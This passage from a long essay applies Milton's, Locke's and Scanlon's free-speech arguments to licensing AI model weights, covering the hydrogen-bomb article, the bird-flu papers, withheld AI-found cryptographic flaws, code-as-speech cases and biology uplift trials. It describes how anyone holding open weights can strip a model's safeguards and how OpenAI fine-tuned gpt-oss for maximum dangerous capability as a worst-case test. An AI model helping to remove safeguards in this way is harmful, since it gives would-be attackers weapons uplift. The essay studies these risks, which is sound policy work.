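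Scanlon himself gave up the original theory for a different reason. In his 1979 essay *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression*, he concluded that the principle protected too much speech. The law forbids deceptive advertising because customers will believe it, and a government that is never allowed to count false belief as a harm would have trouble justifying that ban. He began weighing the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders, and the danger of letting a government regulate a given category of speech, rather than treating autonomy as a fixed limit on the state's authority.

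The revision weakens the protection for persuasion more than it weakens the case against the inventor. Political argument is still well protected, because audiences need to hear it and governments have an obvious motive to abuse any power over it. But those reasons could be false in some cases, so persuasion is no longer protected automatically. The recipe gets little protection under either theory. Bystanders have an overwhelming interest in not being exposed to nerve gas, and hardly anyone has a good use for the instructions.

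### An article about the hydrogen bomb

In 1971 the US government asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart asked what the Court should do if it became convinced that disclosure would result in the deaths of a hundred young men. The lawyer for the *New York Times* answered that it should prevent publication. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Milton* (2023) asks whether it matters how disclosure would lead to the deaths. Scanlon argued in 1972 that it matters a great deal. On his account, the government may count the deaths as a reason to stop publication if an enemy reads where a troopship is and sinks it, but not if soldiers die because readers turn against the war and public support collapses.

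The court let the newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), American courts now require the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety before they will block publication. Eight years after that ruling, a judge decided that a magazine article met this test.

*The Progressive*, a political monthly, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and relied on published material, interviews and factory visits. He believed that secrecy kept citizens from questioning the nuclear weapons programme, and he wanted to show that an outsider could work out the supposed secret. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces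 it, even a private citizen.

In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb would take the resources of a state. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and he compared it to publishing troop movements in wartime. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war, which would make that freedom meaningless.

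No higher court ruled on the order. In September another Madison newspaper printed a letter that covered much of the same material, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

Warren's reasoning was about means, so it is the sort Scanlon allows. But the means were also Morland's evidence. Without the technical passages, readers would have had to take his word that an outsider could discover the design. Physicists could have read the article privately and vouched for it, but readers would then have relied on experts with access to secrets, which Morland objected to. An official who removes only the dangerous part of a text may also remove the support for its argument.

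It is harder to say how much capability the article conveyed. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with its help, though a country that had would be unlikely to disclose it. Mark and Scher observe that most of the science behind the first atomic bomb was already public, and that governments needed infrastructure to turn it into a weapon. A description of a bomb's design is practically useful only to someone who already has nearly everything else needed to build one.

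Sometimes, however, the missing piece is a single fact. From 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard voluntarily withheld several papers from publication for fear of helping Germany to build a bomb. One paper reported a measurement that identified a good material for reactors. According to a history of official secrecy that Mark and Scher quote, German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and spent the rest of the war on an alternative that they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. The withheld paper was an ordinary physics result with no instructions for a weapon, but publishing it might have changed the German programme.

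### The bird flu papers

Late in 2011, two research teams were preparing papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom passed between people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. The teams submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

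An American biosecurity advisory board tried to separate opinion from capability within each paper. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The public would learn that the virus might be able to cause a pandemic without a hostile laboratory learning how to make it do so. The board could only advise, so the journals were free to refuse.

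Many flu researchers objected that the details were the useful part. Other scientists needed them to check the findings, and public health laboratories wanted to know which changes to look for in viruses from farms and markets. Some suggested giving the full papers only to people with a good reason to see them, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who qualified. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, approving Kawaoka's paper unanimously but Fouchier's by only twelve votes to six. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

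Meanwhile the Dutch government had told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to a journal abroad. European rules control the export of dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses, and the government held that the rules covered the methods in his paper. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. This was close to the licensing Milton knew, because an official decided whether a scientist could publish a text. But the rule concerned what somebody could make with the text, and Fouchier was free to argue whatever he liked about bird flu.

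The board's first proposal suggests that people can often tell a conclusion from a method, even in a highly technical paper. The board changed its mind after weighing the benefits of full publication against the likelihood of misuse, and a third of the members who voted on Fouchier's paper disagreed. A reader of either paper would also have needed a well-equipped laboratory and years of training to repeat the work. A text that only people with those resources can use adds less to the general power to do harm than Scanlon's recipe, which anyone could follow in a kitchen. An AI model might narrow that difference by answering a novice's questions, and how far present models do so has to be measured.

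### Mathematics that is also a means of attack

The papers on bombs and viruses described physical things that somebody would still have to make, but in December 2026 the dangerous thing was itself a piece of mathematics. Encryption protects internet messages and payments with mathematical problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve. Somebody who finds a good enough shortcut can read the messages or forge a signature.

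On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". They had reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Three days before the announcement, a joint statement by the NSA (the US codebreaking agency) and two other federal offices had described no "immediate and widespread threat".

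The withheld mathematics is a capability by the test of the determined robber, even though a mathematical argument looks like the clearest case of something Milton would protect. Such an argument consists of statements that a reader can check, and nobody can use it without first following the reasoning and accepting that it is sound. The harm therefore depends on a reader's judgement, but only about whether the method works. An eavesdropper who wants to read other people's messages has already decided that doing so is worthwhile.

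The distinction between opinions and capabilities is therefore not the same as the distinction between ideas and machines. American courts have disagreed about whether computer code counts as speech, and lawyers may have the same argument about model weights. Whatever the courts decide, it isn't enough to say that weights are only information or mathematics, because the withheld findings are only mathematics too.

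The same week shows how much capabilities vary. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. One contained a new method of attack. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two attacks that its model helped to find, one on a new digital signature scheme and the other on a cut-down version of a standard cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

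All these results describe how to attack something, so they all count as capabilities rather than opinions. Anthropic published the ones that nobody could use against working systems and withheld the ones that concerned cryptography in use. Before the announcement, Schneier (2026) had drawn a similar line in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, writing that a result may astonish cryptographers and deserve publication but still be a long way from breaking operational traffic. That is a difference of degree, and the line will shift as computers get faster and mathematicians improve on each other's methods.

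Secrecy about a capability can also leave public debate less informed. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote on 4 December that the people who understood the discovery were, as far as he knew, sworn to secrecy, and that everyone else had to work from hints. One company's chief executive advised people to assume that both main methods of encrypting web traffic were affected, while a former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian feared that panic would lead to hurried upgrades that cost more and took important systems down. He also asked whether the NSA had known of the weaknesses for years and kept quiet in order to exploit them. Free speech is supposed to let people argue about such questions of government conduct, but this one is harder to answer without seeing the findings.

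The warning itself may reveal something about the attack. Soghoian describes a cryptographic engineer who looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred what kind of attack the companies had found. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. Still, website operators needed to know only that they should change their encryption sooner, and the companies and the government could tell them that without explaining how to break it.

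Secrecy of this kind can also be temporary, whereas the licensers of 1662 had in mind no date after which heresy could be published. Once everyone has moved to sound encryption, an attack on the old kind can do little new damage, although a spy who has stored old messages could still read them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports holding back discoveries that threaten systems in use while engineers work out how to protect them. She distinguishes this from slowing research down, and thinks cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it. (She is a cryptographer at MIT and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) A group of 21 cryptographers has formed to advise on disclosure, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*.

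As far as their statement shows, nobody ordered Anthropic or OpenAI to withhold anything, so their decision, like Szilard's, was not prior restraint. But it does show that two companies whose staff publish a great deal of mathematics did not think every theorem should be published as soon as someone proves it.

### Locke's hands

Locke would not have been persuaded by the distinction between opinions and operational capabilities. He compared gagging a man to shackling his hands, and he thought the law should leave both tongue and hands free. The use of one's hands is clearly an operational capability, so showing that a model supplies means rather than opinions does not put it outside his argument.

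His comparison works because a violent man can attack only a few people before others use their own hands to stop him. Suppose instead that anyone could kill a whole city by clenching a fist, which is something like the power Scanlon's recipe would give everybody. Locke's readers would then have found the comparison much less reassuring. They might still have hated the idea of fetters, but they could not have relied on constables and courts to deal with the danger.

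Fetters also take away nearly everything a person can do, including earning a living, while a ban on one recipe takes away almost nothing. Refusing to license a general AI model falls between the two, since the weights that help one person with an attack help thousands of others to translate letters or repair software. Such a refusal is therefore more like fettering than Scanlon's example suggests. Unlike fetters, though, it leaves people with every ability they already had. It stops a developer from giving the public a new one, and going without that may still be a great loss.

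English law in Locke's time left people's hands free but restricted some other means of violence. The Militia Act of 1662, passed in the same year as the Licensing Act, let the officers in charge of each county's militia have arms seized from anyone they judged dangerous to the peace of the kingdom. In 1689 Parliament barred Catholics who refused a religious declaration from keeping weapons or gunpowder, except what local justices allowed them for defending their homes. Readers of Locke's memorandum, written about five years later, would have known that the state sometimes took weapons away before anyone had used them.

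These laws are a poor model. They singled people out for their religion or on an officer's suspicion, and Locke had warned against restraining people on suspicion. They show only that the law distinguished a fist from a barrel of gunpowder. A musket can kill more people than a fist, but both are means of doing harm, so the distinction was again one of degree.

Parliament also treated gunpowder differently from books about it. John Bate's *The Mysteryes of Nature and Art*, published in 1634, included a treatise on making fireworks, and the Act of 1662 did not single out such works as dangerous. The authorities could be relaxed about the instructions, presumably because a reader still had to obtain the powder or its ingredients. A program that breaks into computers requires no such further step, since anyone who has the file can run it. A model that explains how to grow a virus is closer to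 Bate's book, because its user still needs equipment and materials, though its instruction may be far better.

Opinions and capabilities differ in kind, because an opinion such as a heresy can do harm only by persuading someone, whereas a capability can help someone who already intends harm. A developer therefore cannot defend the release of a model that could help a willing attacker by arguing that publications harm only by persuading. But this difference does not show that the state should license capabilities, because most of them, like hands or chemistry textbooks, can be used for harm but do not warrant a licence. The case for a licence has to rest on how much power a model adds, how many people get it and whether anyone can stop misuse in time, all of which are matters of degree.

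### Models that persuade

Some people worry about models because they are persuasive, and on this point the difference in kind between opinions and operational capabilities favours release. An official who refused to license a model because its users might come to believe its arguments about religion or immigration would be licensing opinions, whatever the statute called it. Any harm would come about as Milton described, through readers who weigh what they have read and accept it. Showing that the model argues better than any pamphleteer would not justify the refusal, because the arguments against licensing already cover very persuasive writing. Scanlon's tract was effective enough to start a civil war, and the anonymous discourse from Delft was good enough to convert Arminius.

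Persuasiveness is itself a capability, as an official might answer, and a model that can hold ten thousand conversations at once gives a propagandist the means to win people over. So does a printing press, and the Act of 1662 limited the number of printers because presses spread opinions. If the only harm is that people hold an opinion the government dislikes, calling the model a tool does not make it a different kind of harm.

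Fraud is different because the victim is judging from false information about what is happening. A woman who sends money to a caller who sounds like her grandson has not been persuaded of a doctrine, and she would refuse if she knew who was speaking. Her case resembles the deceptive advertising that led Scanlon to revise his principle. A law can target impersonation and fraud specifically without giving anyone the power to regulate arguments.

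The hardest models to classify would be those that change people's minds without giving them reasons, perhaps by working on a lonely user's attachment over many months. Scanlon sought to protect expression that moves people by reasons they themselves consider good, so his argument would not clearly cover this kind of influence. But an official who dislikes an argument can easily describe it as manipulation. Locke's complaint about the word "offensive" would apply to a statute that let officials refuse to license a model for being "manipulative", unless the statute specified what they had to prove.

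## Are model weights more like a book or a tool?

The distinction between opinions and operational capabilities is hard to apply to language models because a single model supplies both. Somebody can ask a model for an essay on religious toleration and then ask it to find a flaw in a bank's software. An editor could have cut the technical passages from Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb and printed the rest, but nobody yet knows how to remove dangerous capabilities from a model's weights as cleanly.

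### What the file contains

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, points out that weights do nothing until separate software runs them. When a user types a question, that software breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers from the weights. It then combines those numbers with more of the weights by multiplying and adding, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, whether the output is an essay or a computer program.

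The same weights can produce both arguments and programs because developers train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which includes sermons, political pamphlets, programs, and programmers' discussions of what went wrong with them. The model predicts arguments better if its weights capture how people argue, and programs better if they also capture what programs do. Developers often train the model further on tasks that a computer can check, such as repairing a faulty program until it passes its tests. All this training changes the same file, which has no separate chapters on toleration and software flaws that would let someone keep the first and remove the second.

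A file of model weights shows how many layers the model has and how big they are, followed by billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, prints a few lines of Python code alongside some weights to show the difference. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot say what the numbers mean.

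Researchers can learn more by running a model and recording the numbers it computes as it answers. They have found patterns in these numbers that correspond to particular things, such as a city or a mistake in a program, and can sometimes change the answer by altering a pattern. But the easiest way to find out what a model will produce about toleration is still to ask it. Because models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) suggests that a model may be a kind of database, though nobody can browse it.

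### Three cases about computer code

American courts have already considered computer code, which both expresses ideas and does a job. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read, and another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer can execute. Source code therefore explains a method to people and, once translated with a few keystrokes, lets a computer carry it out.

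As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method that he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he would need a licence to export any of the three, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), three federal appeal judges considered whether the government could make him get a licence to publish Snuffle.

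The Commerce Department then took over the licensing. Its rules treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it, but the same code printed on paper generally needed no licence. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline for deciding, and applicants could not appeal the decision to a court.

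Two of the three judges ruled for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas as mathematicians use equations, so a rule requiring permission to publish it was a prior restraint. The government said it cared only about the code's power to control a computer. Fletcher answered that "one drop" of function could not remove the code's protection as speech, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands and the government could then claim control over speech.

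Snuffle was a good example for this argument because its source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything until somebody added a missing component. Bernstein also meant it partly as a protest against a distinction in the export rules that he thought absurd. The dissenting judge, T. G. Nelson, replied that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code.

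Fletcher kept the ruling narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and in a footnote she left open whether object code has any protection. She objected to this licensing scheme because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion, and lacked firm deadlines and court review. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its encryption rules first, according to Atkinson and colleagues. The opinion therefore binds no court, though other judges have often cited it.

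Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials told him that the export rules covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but he would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges thought a court should consider the code's function later, when it weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. The government would then have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges did not do this weighing. They sent the case back to the lower court because the rules had just changed.

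The legal scholar Orin Kerr, in a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, objected that everything conveys information about itself. The best way to explain a new padlock is to let someone take it apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. Kerr's objection defeats any rule that protects a thing merely because people can learn from it. It is less damaging to the case for protecting source code, which, unlike a padlock, is written partly for other programmers to read.

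Eric Corley, the publisher of *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, ran a website that posted DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from films on DVD (Hilden, *The Dubious Logic of Prohibiting Journalists from Posting or Even Linking*, 2001). Film studios sued him under a copyright statute that bans trafficking in such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code can be speech, even if few people can read it. But it upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS or link to it, because the statute was aimed at what the program did.

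The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. They reasoned that a recipe or blueprint does nothing until somebody understands it and acts on it, whereas a person can start a program with a click. For blueprints, they accepted something close to Milton's premise that a book does harm only through the judgement of a reader, but they rejected that premise for programs.

A more recent copyright case, *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), had the same outcome. According to Atkinson and colleagues, the government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, but it won because the statute was aimed at the code's function. Under this approach, even when a developer shows that code is speech, the court still asks whether the government is trying to control what the code expresses or what it does.

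### Two laws to test the theories on

Lawyers disagree about how far these decisions apply to weights. Two imaginary laws help illustrate the disagreement. The first, the criticism ban, forbids releasing any model that criticises the government. The second, the bioweapons threshold, forbids releasing any model that scores above a set level in tests of how much it would help a person make a biological weapon. Both laws cover open-weight release and access through a developer's servers. An official could enforce either by testing each model before approving it, and both would keep the same sort of file from the public. The comparison assumes for now that the weapons tests measure what they are supposed to.

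### Weights as instructions to a machine

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. He reasons that the amendment protects communication between people, while weights mainly control how a computer processes an input, and even experts do not use them to explain ideas to one another. One could object that a seismograph's raw readings are just as hard to read, yet they are scientific data and may be protected. Rozenshtein replies that weights are mainly used to make a computer do something, not to describe the world.

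Mark and Scher also judge that weights are probably unprotected, but they think the algorithms for training and running a model probably are protected, because engineers write them, discuss them and teach them to students. They compare software to a skyscraper, whose architectural plans are expressive while its lift shafts and fire exits are functional. They say the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, but this overstates the decision, since Fletcher's footnote left the question open. Their better argument is that nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, the way cryptographers could discuss Snuffle line by line. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree and class distributing weights as conduct.

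If these writers are right, the bioweapons threshold is probably constitutional. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article by Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, defended a similar rule in a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded extreme dangers, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, or to take precautions against misuse. The article compared this requirement to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which is valid even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

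The three lawyers agree that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. This theory has more difficulty explaining why, because if weights are not speech, a law about weights might seem to raise no free speech question. Rozenshtein argues in his own article that restricting weights may violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He points out that the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not itself protected. The theory therefore gives the right answer about the criticism ban only if it also takes users' rights into account.

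### Whose speech is the output?

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argues that a model's answers are not protected speech, even though they look much more like speech than its weights do. Protected speech, he argues, requires a speaker who has First Amendment rights and is communicating something. A model has no such rights, and its developers do not know or endorse most of what it produces. Salib compares them to parents, who do not speak through everything their child says. The answer is not the user's speech either, because she asked for something she did not already have. He would still give the outputs some weaker protection, because people have an interest in hearing them and can use them to compose their own speech.

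The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Salib quotes and disagrees with, treats the user as the speaker. In his view, if a woman uses a model to produce a leaflet and the government bans the leaflet, it is regulating her, even though a machine supplied the words. Mark and Scher similarly regard text that a person makes with a model as amplified human speech. They admit that the user controls the model less than a painter controls a brush, but doubt that a court would call the result unintentional.

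That seems right once she has read the leaflet and decided to hand it out. It is less convincing for an answer she has only just received, and it does not apply when a model writes commands that other software runs without anyone reading them. Sunstein's argument covers people who adopt a model's words, but much of the danger from an operational capability does not involve anyone doing so.

Salib and Sunstein would both have grounds to reject the criticism ban. Sunstein could say that it deprives people of a way to write criticism. Salib favours a weaker constitutional test, intermediate scrutiny, but he could say that even this test requires the government to have an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and that suppressing expression is this ban's only aim. The bioweapons threshold would probably pass the same test. On Sunstein's view, it might also burden people who wanted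 to use the model for their leaflets, but only slightly if another model would work just as well.

Atkinson and colleagues go further than Salib. They argue that general-purpose models lack intentions, so almost none of their outputs are speech, and users therefore have little or no right to receive them. This view makes the bioweapons threshold easy to defend but leaves almost no grounds for objecting to the criticism ban. They accept that an output may be speech if the developer directed the model to produce a particular message. That exception would help a developer who directed its model to criticise the government, but most models produce such criticism only because users ask for it. A theory that gives those users so little protection is probably mistaken.

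### Weights as a body of speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, nearly reverses Mark and Scher's ranking. He thinks algorithms are usually instructions, which the government may regulate fairly freely, but that a language model's weights are data representing an enormous body of speech. He argues that the training text is speech, and that choosing and arranging other people's speech is also protected, as the Supreme Court said of social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The choice of text affects what a model says. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on transcripts from its rival MSNBC. He thinks the text keeps its protection when it is turned into weights, just as digital photographs are protected even though they are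 unreadable until software decodes them.

The comparison with photographs shows that unreadability alone cannot settle whether weights are more like a book or a tool. Unlike an image file, which software turns back into a picture somebody took, a model can produce text that nobody wrote. Paradis accepts that a model abstracts from its sources far more than a compressed file does, but sees no reason in existing law for that to matter. However, he argues that the model deserves protection because of the speech it was made from, and that argument gets weaker the further the weights are from that speech.

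His account also explains a model's opinions better than its skills. A model may get its outlook from the sources its developer chose, but its ability to break into computers may owe much to practice on tasks that another program graded. Paradis sets aside models that play Go or predict the shapes of proteins, and assumes they get only the protection the law gives scientific data. A language model that learned to attack software by trial and error somewhat resembles those models.

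If weights are pure speech, a law restricting them must survive strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling government aim and be narrowly tailored to that aim. The criticism ban would fail this test. Paradis describes a real counterpart in China, where the rules require AI systems to uphold "socialist core values". Officials there review a model's training data and its answers, much as English bishops reviewed manuscripts in 1662. Developers remove problematic material and compile lists of sensitive words, including "Winnie the Pooh".

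The bioweapons threshold could survive strict scrutiny, because preventing mass death is a compelling interest. The dispute would be over whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, such as filtering a model's answers on the developer's servers. The government could more easily show that filtering is inadequate for open weights, which anyone can run without the filter, than for models accessed through those servers. Paradis himself says that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny. He also thinks existing law would support a ban on AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs.

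### The reader's right and the programmer's

Barthold (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* that it hardly matters whether anyone is speaking, because Americans have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court did this to protect people who wanted to read the propaganda. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it ruled that a city could not hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Barthold infers that the government may not restrict what people read by putting pressure on AI companies.

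Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and limit a model's answers. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), he replies that "a book is a product" to those who say a model is merely a product.

At least one judge was not ready to accept that a model's outputs are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son, who had been exchanging messages with one of its characters, took his own life. The judge refused to dismiss the case, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The case later settled. In another case, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires disclosures from AI developers. LawAI reports that a federal judge declined to block the law in March 2026 but warned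 that xAI might still win. Neither case was about a ban on releasing a model.

Barthold gives the best explanation of what is wrong with the criticism ban, because his argument does not require a human author for each answer. The ban takes something from a citizen who wants to hear the case against the government, whether a journalist or a machine wrote it. His argument is less useful against the bioweapons threshold. The cases he relies on are mostly about people who wanted to read something, such as a magazine from Peking, and make up their own minds, which is not much like running a program without reading it.

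Instructions for making a weapon are a harder case, because people do read them. Barthold leaves the states only narrow room to regulate what models produce, and he might say that this law covers too much. But a right to receive information can hardly be stronger when the information comes from a machine. If the law may stop Scanlon's inventor from handing out his recipe for nerve gas, readers have no better claim to get the same recipe from a model.

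In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026), a lawyer who represents clients against internet censors, writes that developing software is generally protected expression in America unless the developer intends to commit or assist a crime. He adds that history shows the state is the worst custodian of powerful technologies for publishing and analysing data. If he is right, the criticism ban fails. The bioweapons threshold is hard to defend too, because a developer could release a very dangerous model without wanting anyone to misuse it.

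However, Byrne's general rule goes beyond the court decisions. Fletcher thought much software was not expressive at all, and the order against Corley did not depend on his wanting to help anyone pirate a film. Byrne also mentions that one could argue for forcing Anthropic to release its weights so that everyone would have an AI for personal defence, and calls this a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment protects the right to bear arms, so anyone who made that argument would be defending open weights as useful weapons, and therefore as a tool.

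### Milton's reasons and the First Amendment

A judge in these disputes has to decide what the American Constitution protects. Whether it is wise or just to require permission to release a model is a separate question, which also arises in countries with no First Amendment. Milton and Locke were arguing about what Parliament ought to do, at a time when no court could have struck down the Licensing Act.

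Salib's point that nobody is speaking may therefore matter more to a court than it would have to Milton, whose argument is mostly about readers. Milton did write that books preserve "the purest efficacy and extraction of that living intellect that bred them", and no single intellect bred a set of weights. His complaint that licensing treats a learned author like a schoolboy also does not apply to an essay that nobody wrote. But he thought a careful reader could learn from a bad book and that people understand a truth better when they have had to defend it. Someone who asks a model for the best case against her own religion can benefit in both ways, provided she thinks about the answer instead of copying it out.

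So Milton's reasons apply to the criticism ban even if a court decides that weights are only a tool, because the official who enforces the ban is worried that people will read criticism and agree with it. That is true even though the criticism is stored as numbers and the same numbers can also be used to repair software.

The bioweapons threshold might be unconstitutional if a court accepted Paradis's view and found the law too broad. Milton's premise about the reader's judgement would still not count against the threshold, because the official is worried about people who already want to spread a disease and might now be able to.

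The law would still keep the whole file from the public, including whatever in it enables the model to write an essay on toleration. Milton said that good and evil grow up together almost inseparably. They are harder to separate in weights than in most books, since a licenser can at least find the offending page of a book. Public debate would lose little as long as people could make the same arguments with other models or on their own. Medicine might lose more, if the knowledge of biology that puts a model over the threshold also makes it useful for developing vaccines.

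## How much released weights add to the power to do harm

A law like the hypothetical bioweapons threshold works only if somebody can measure how much a model would help a person make a weapon. Researchers have been trying to measure this since about 2023. By the end of 2026 they knew much more about how much models help someone break into a computer than about how much they help someone grow a virus. The argument that models give people an operational capability depends on these results.

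### What to compare a model with

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with what they could otherwise use. A model can correctly explain how a disease spreads and still provide no uplift, because library books explain it too. The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the web alone or the web and a model. If 5 in 100 people succeed with the web alone and 10 in 100 succeed when they also have a model, the model has doubled the success rate and added five successes per hundred attempts. The number of added successes matters more to a government than the doubling, because doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds only one success per million attempts, though even one might be too many if the weapon could start a pandemic.

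A new open-weight release increases the power to do harm only by what it can do beyond the tools people already have. In 2023, those tools were search engines and textbooks. Now they also include every model whose weights are already released, and closed models to the extent that their filters let an attacker get help.

Developers often make a narrow version of this comparison, asking whether their model goes much beyond the open models already available. That is a fair question about a single release. But if each release is only slightly ahead of the last, every developer can truthfully say its model adds very little, even though a year of such releases has added a lot. A legislature deciding whether to require licences at all would have to look at the whole series.

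Safeguards make it harder to measure how much released weights add to the power to do harm, because anyone who has the weights can remove them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9 per cent of the time on average. That figure describes how Beam responds to ordinary users and can't be used to predict how it would respond to someone who had altered it.

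A more useful test assumes that the attacker has already altered the model. OpenAI ran one on gpt-oss, its open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private versions to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at attacking computers. Even these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below "High" risk under the company's own safety rules, though they were perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests some other open model already scored about as well. These results helped persuade the company to release the weights.

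The test was severe in one respect, because few attackers could train a model as skilfully as OpenAI can. But OpenAI also chose the risk level, ran the tests and wanted to publish the model. The result also reflects only the methods available at the time, and people may later find ways to get more capability out of the same weights.

### Novices in a laboratory

Until 2026, biology trials were too small to settle much. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists no significant uplift in a 2024 exercise with fifteen teams or in a trial that Anthropic ran with thirty experts. A laboratory trial with eight people also found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten people had results that favoured the model but was too small to be conclusive. The same table lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from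 a trial that did not involve laboratory work.

The largest public laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants. They were recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant bench work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks were to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure a quantity of RNA. Together these tasks resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was one that researchers use to carry genes into cells and isn't known to cause disease.

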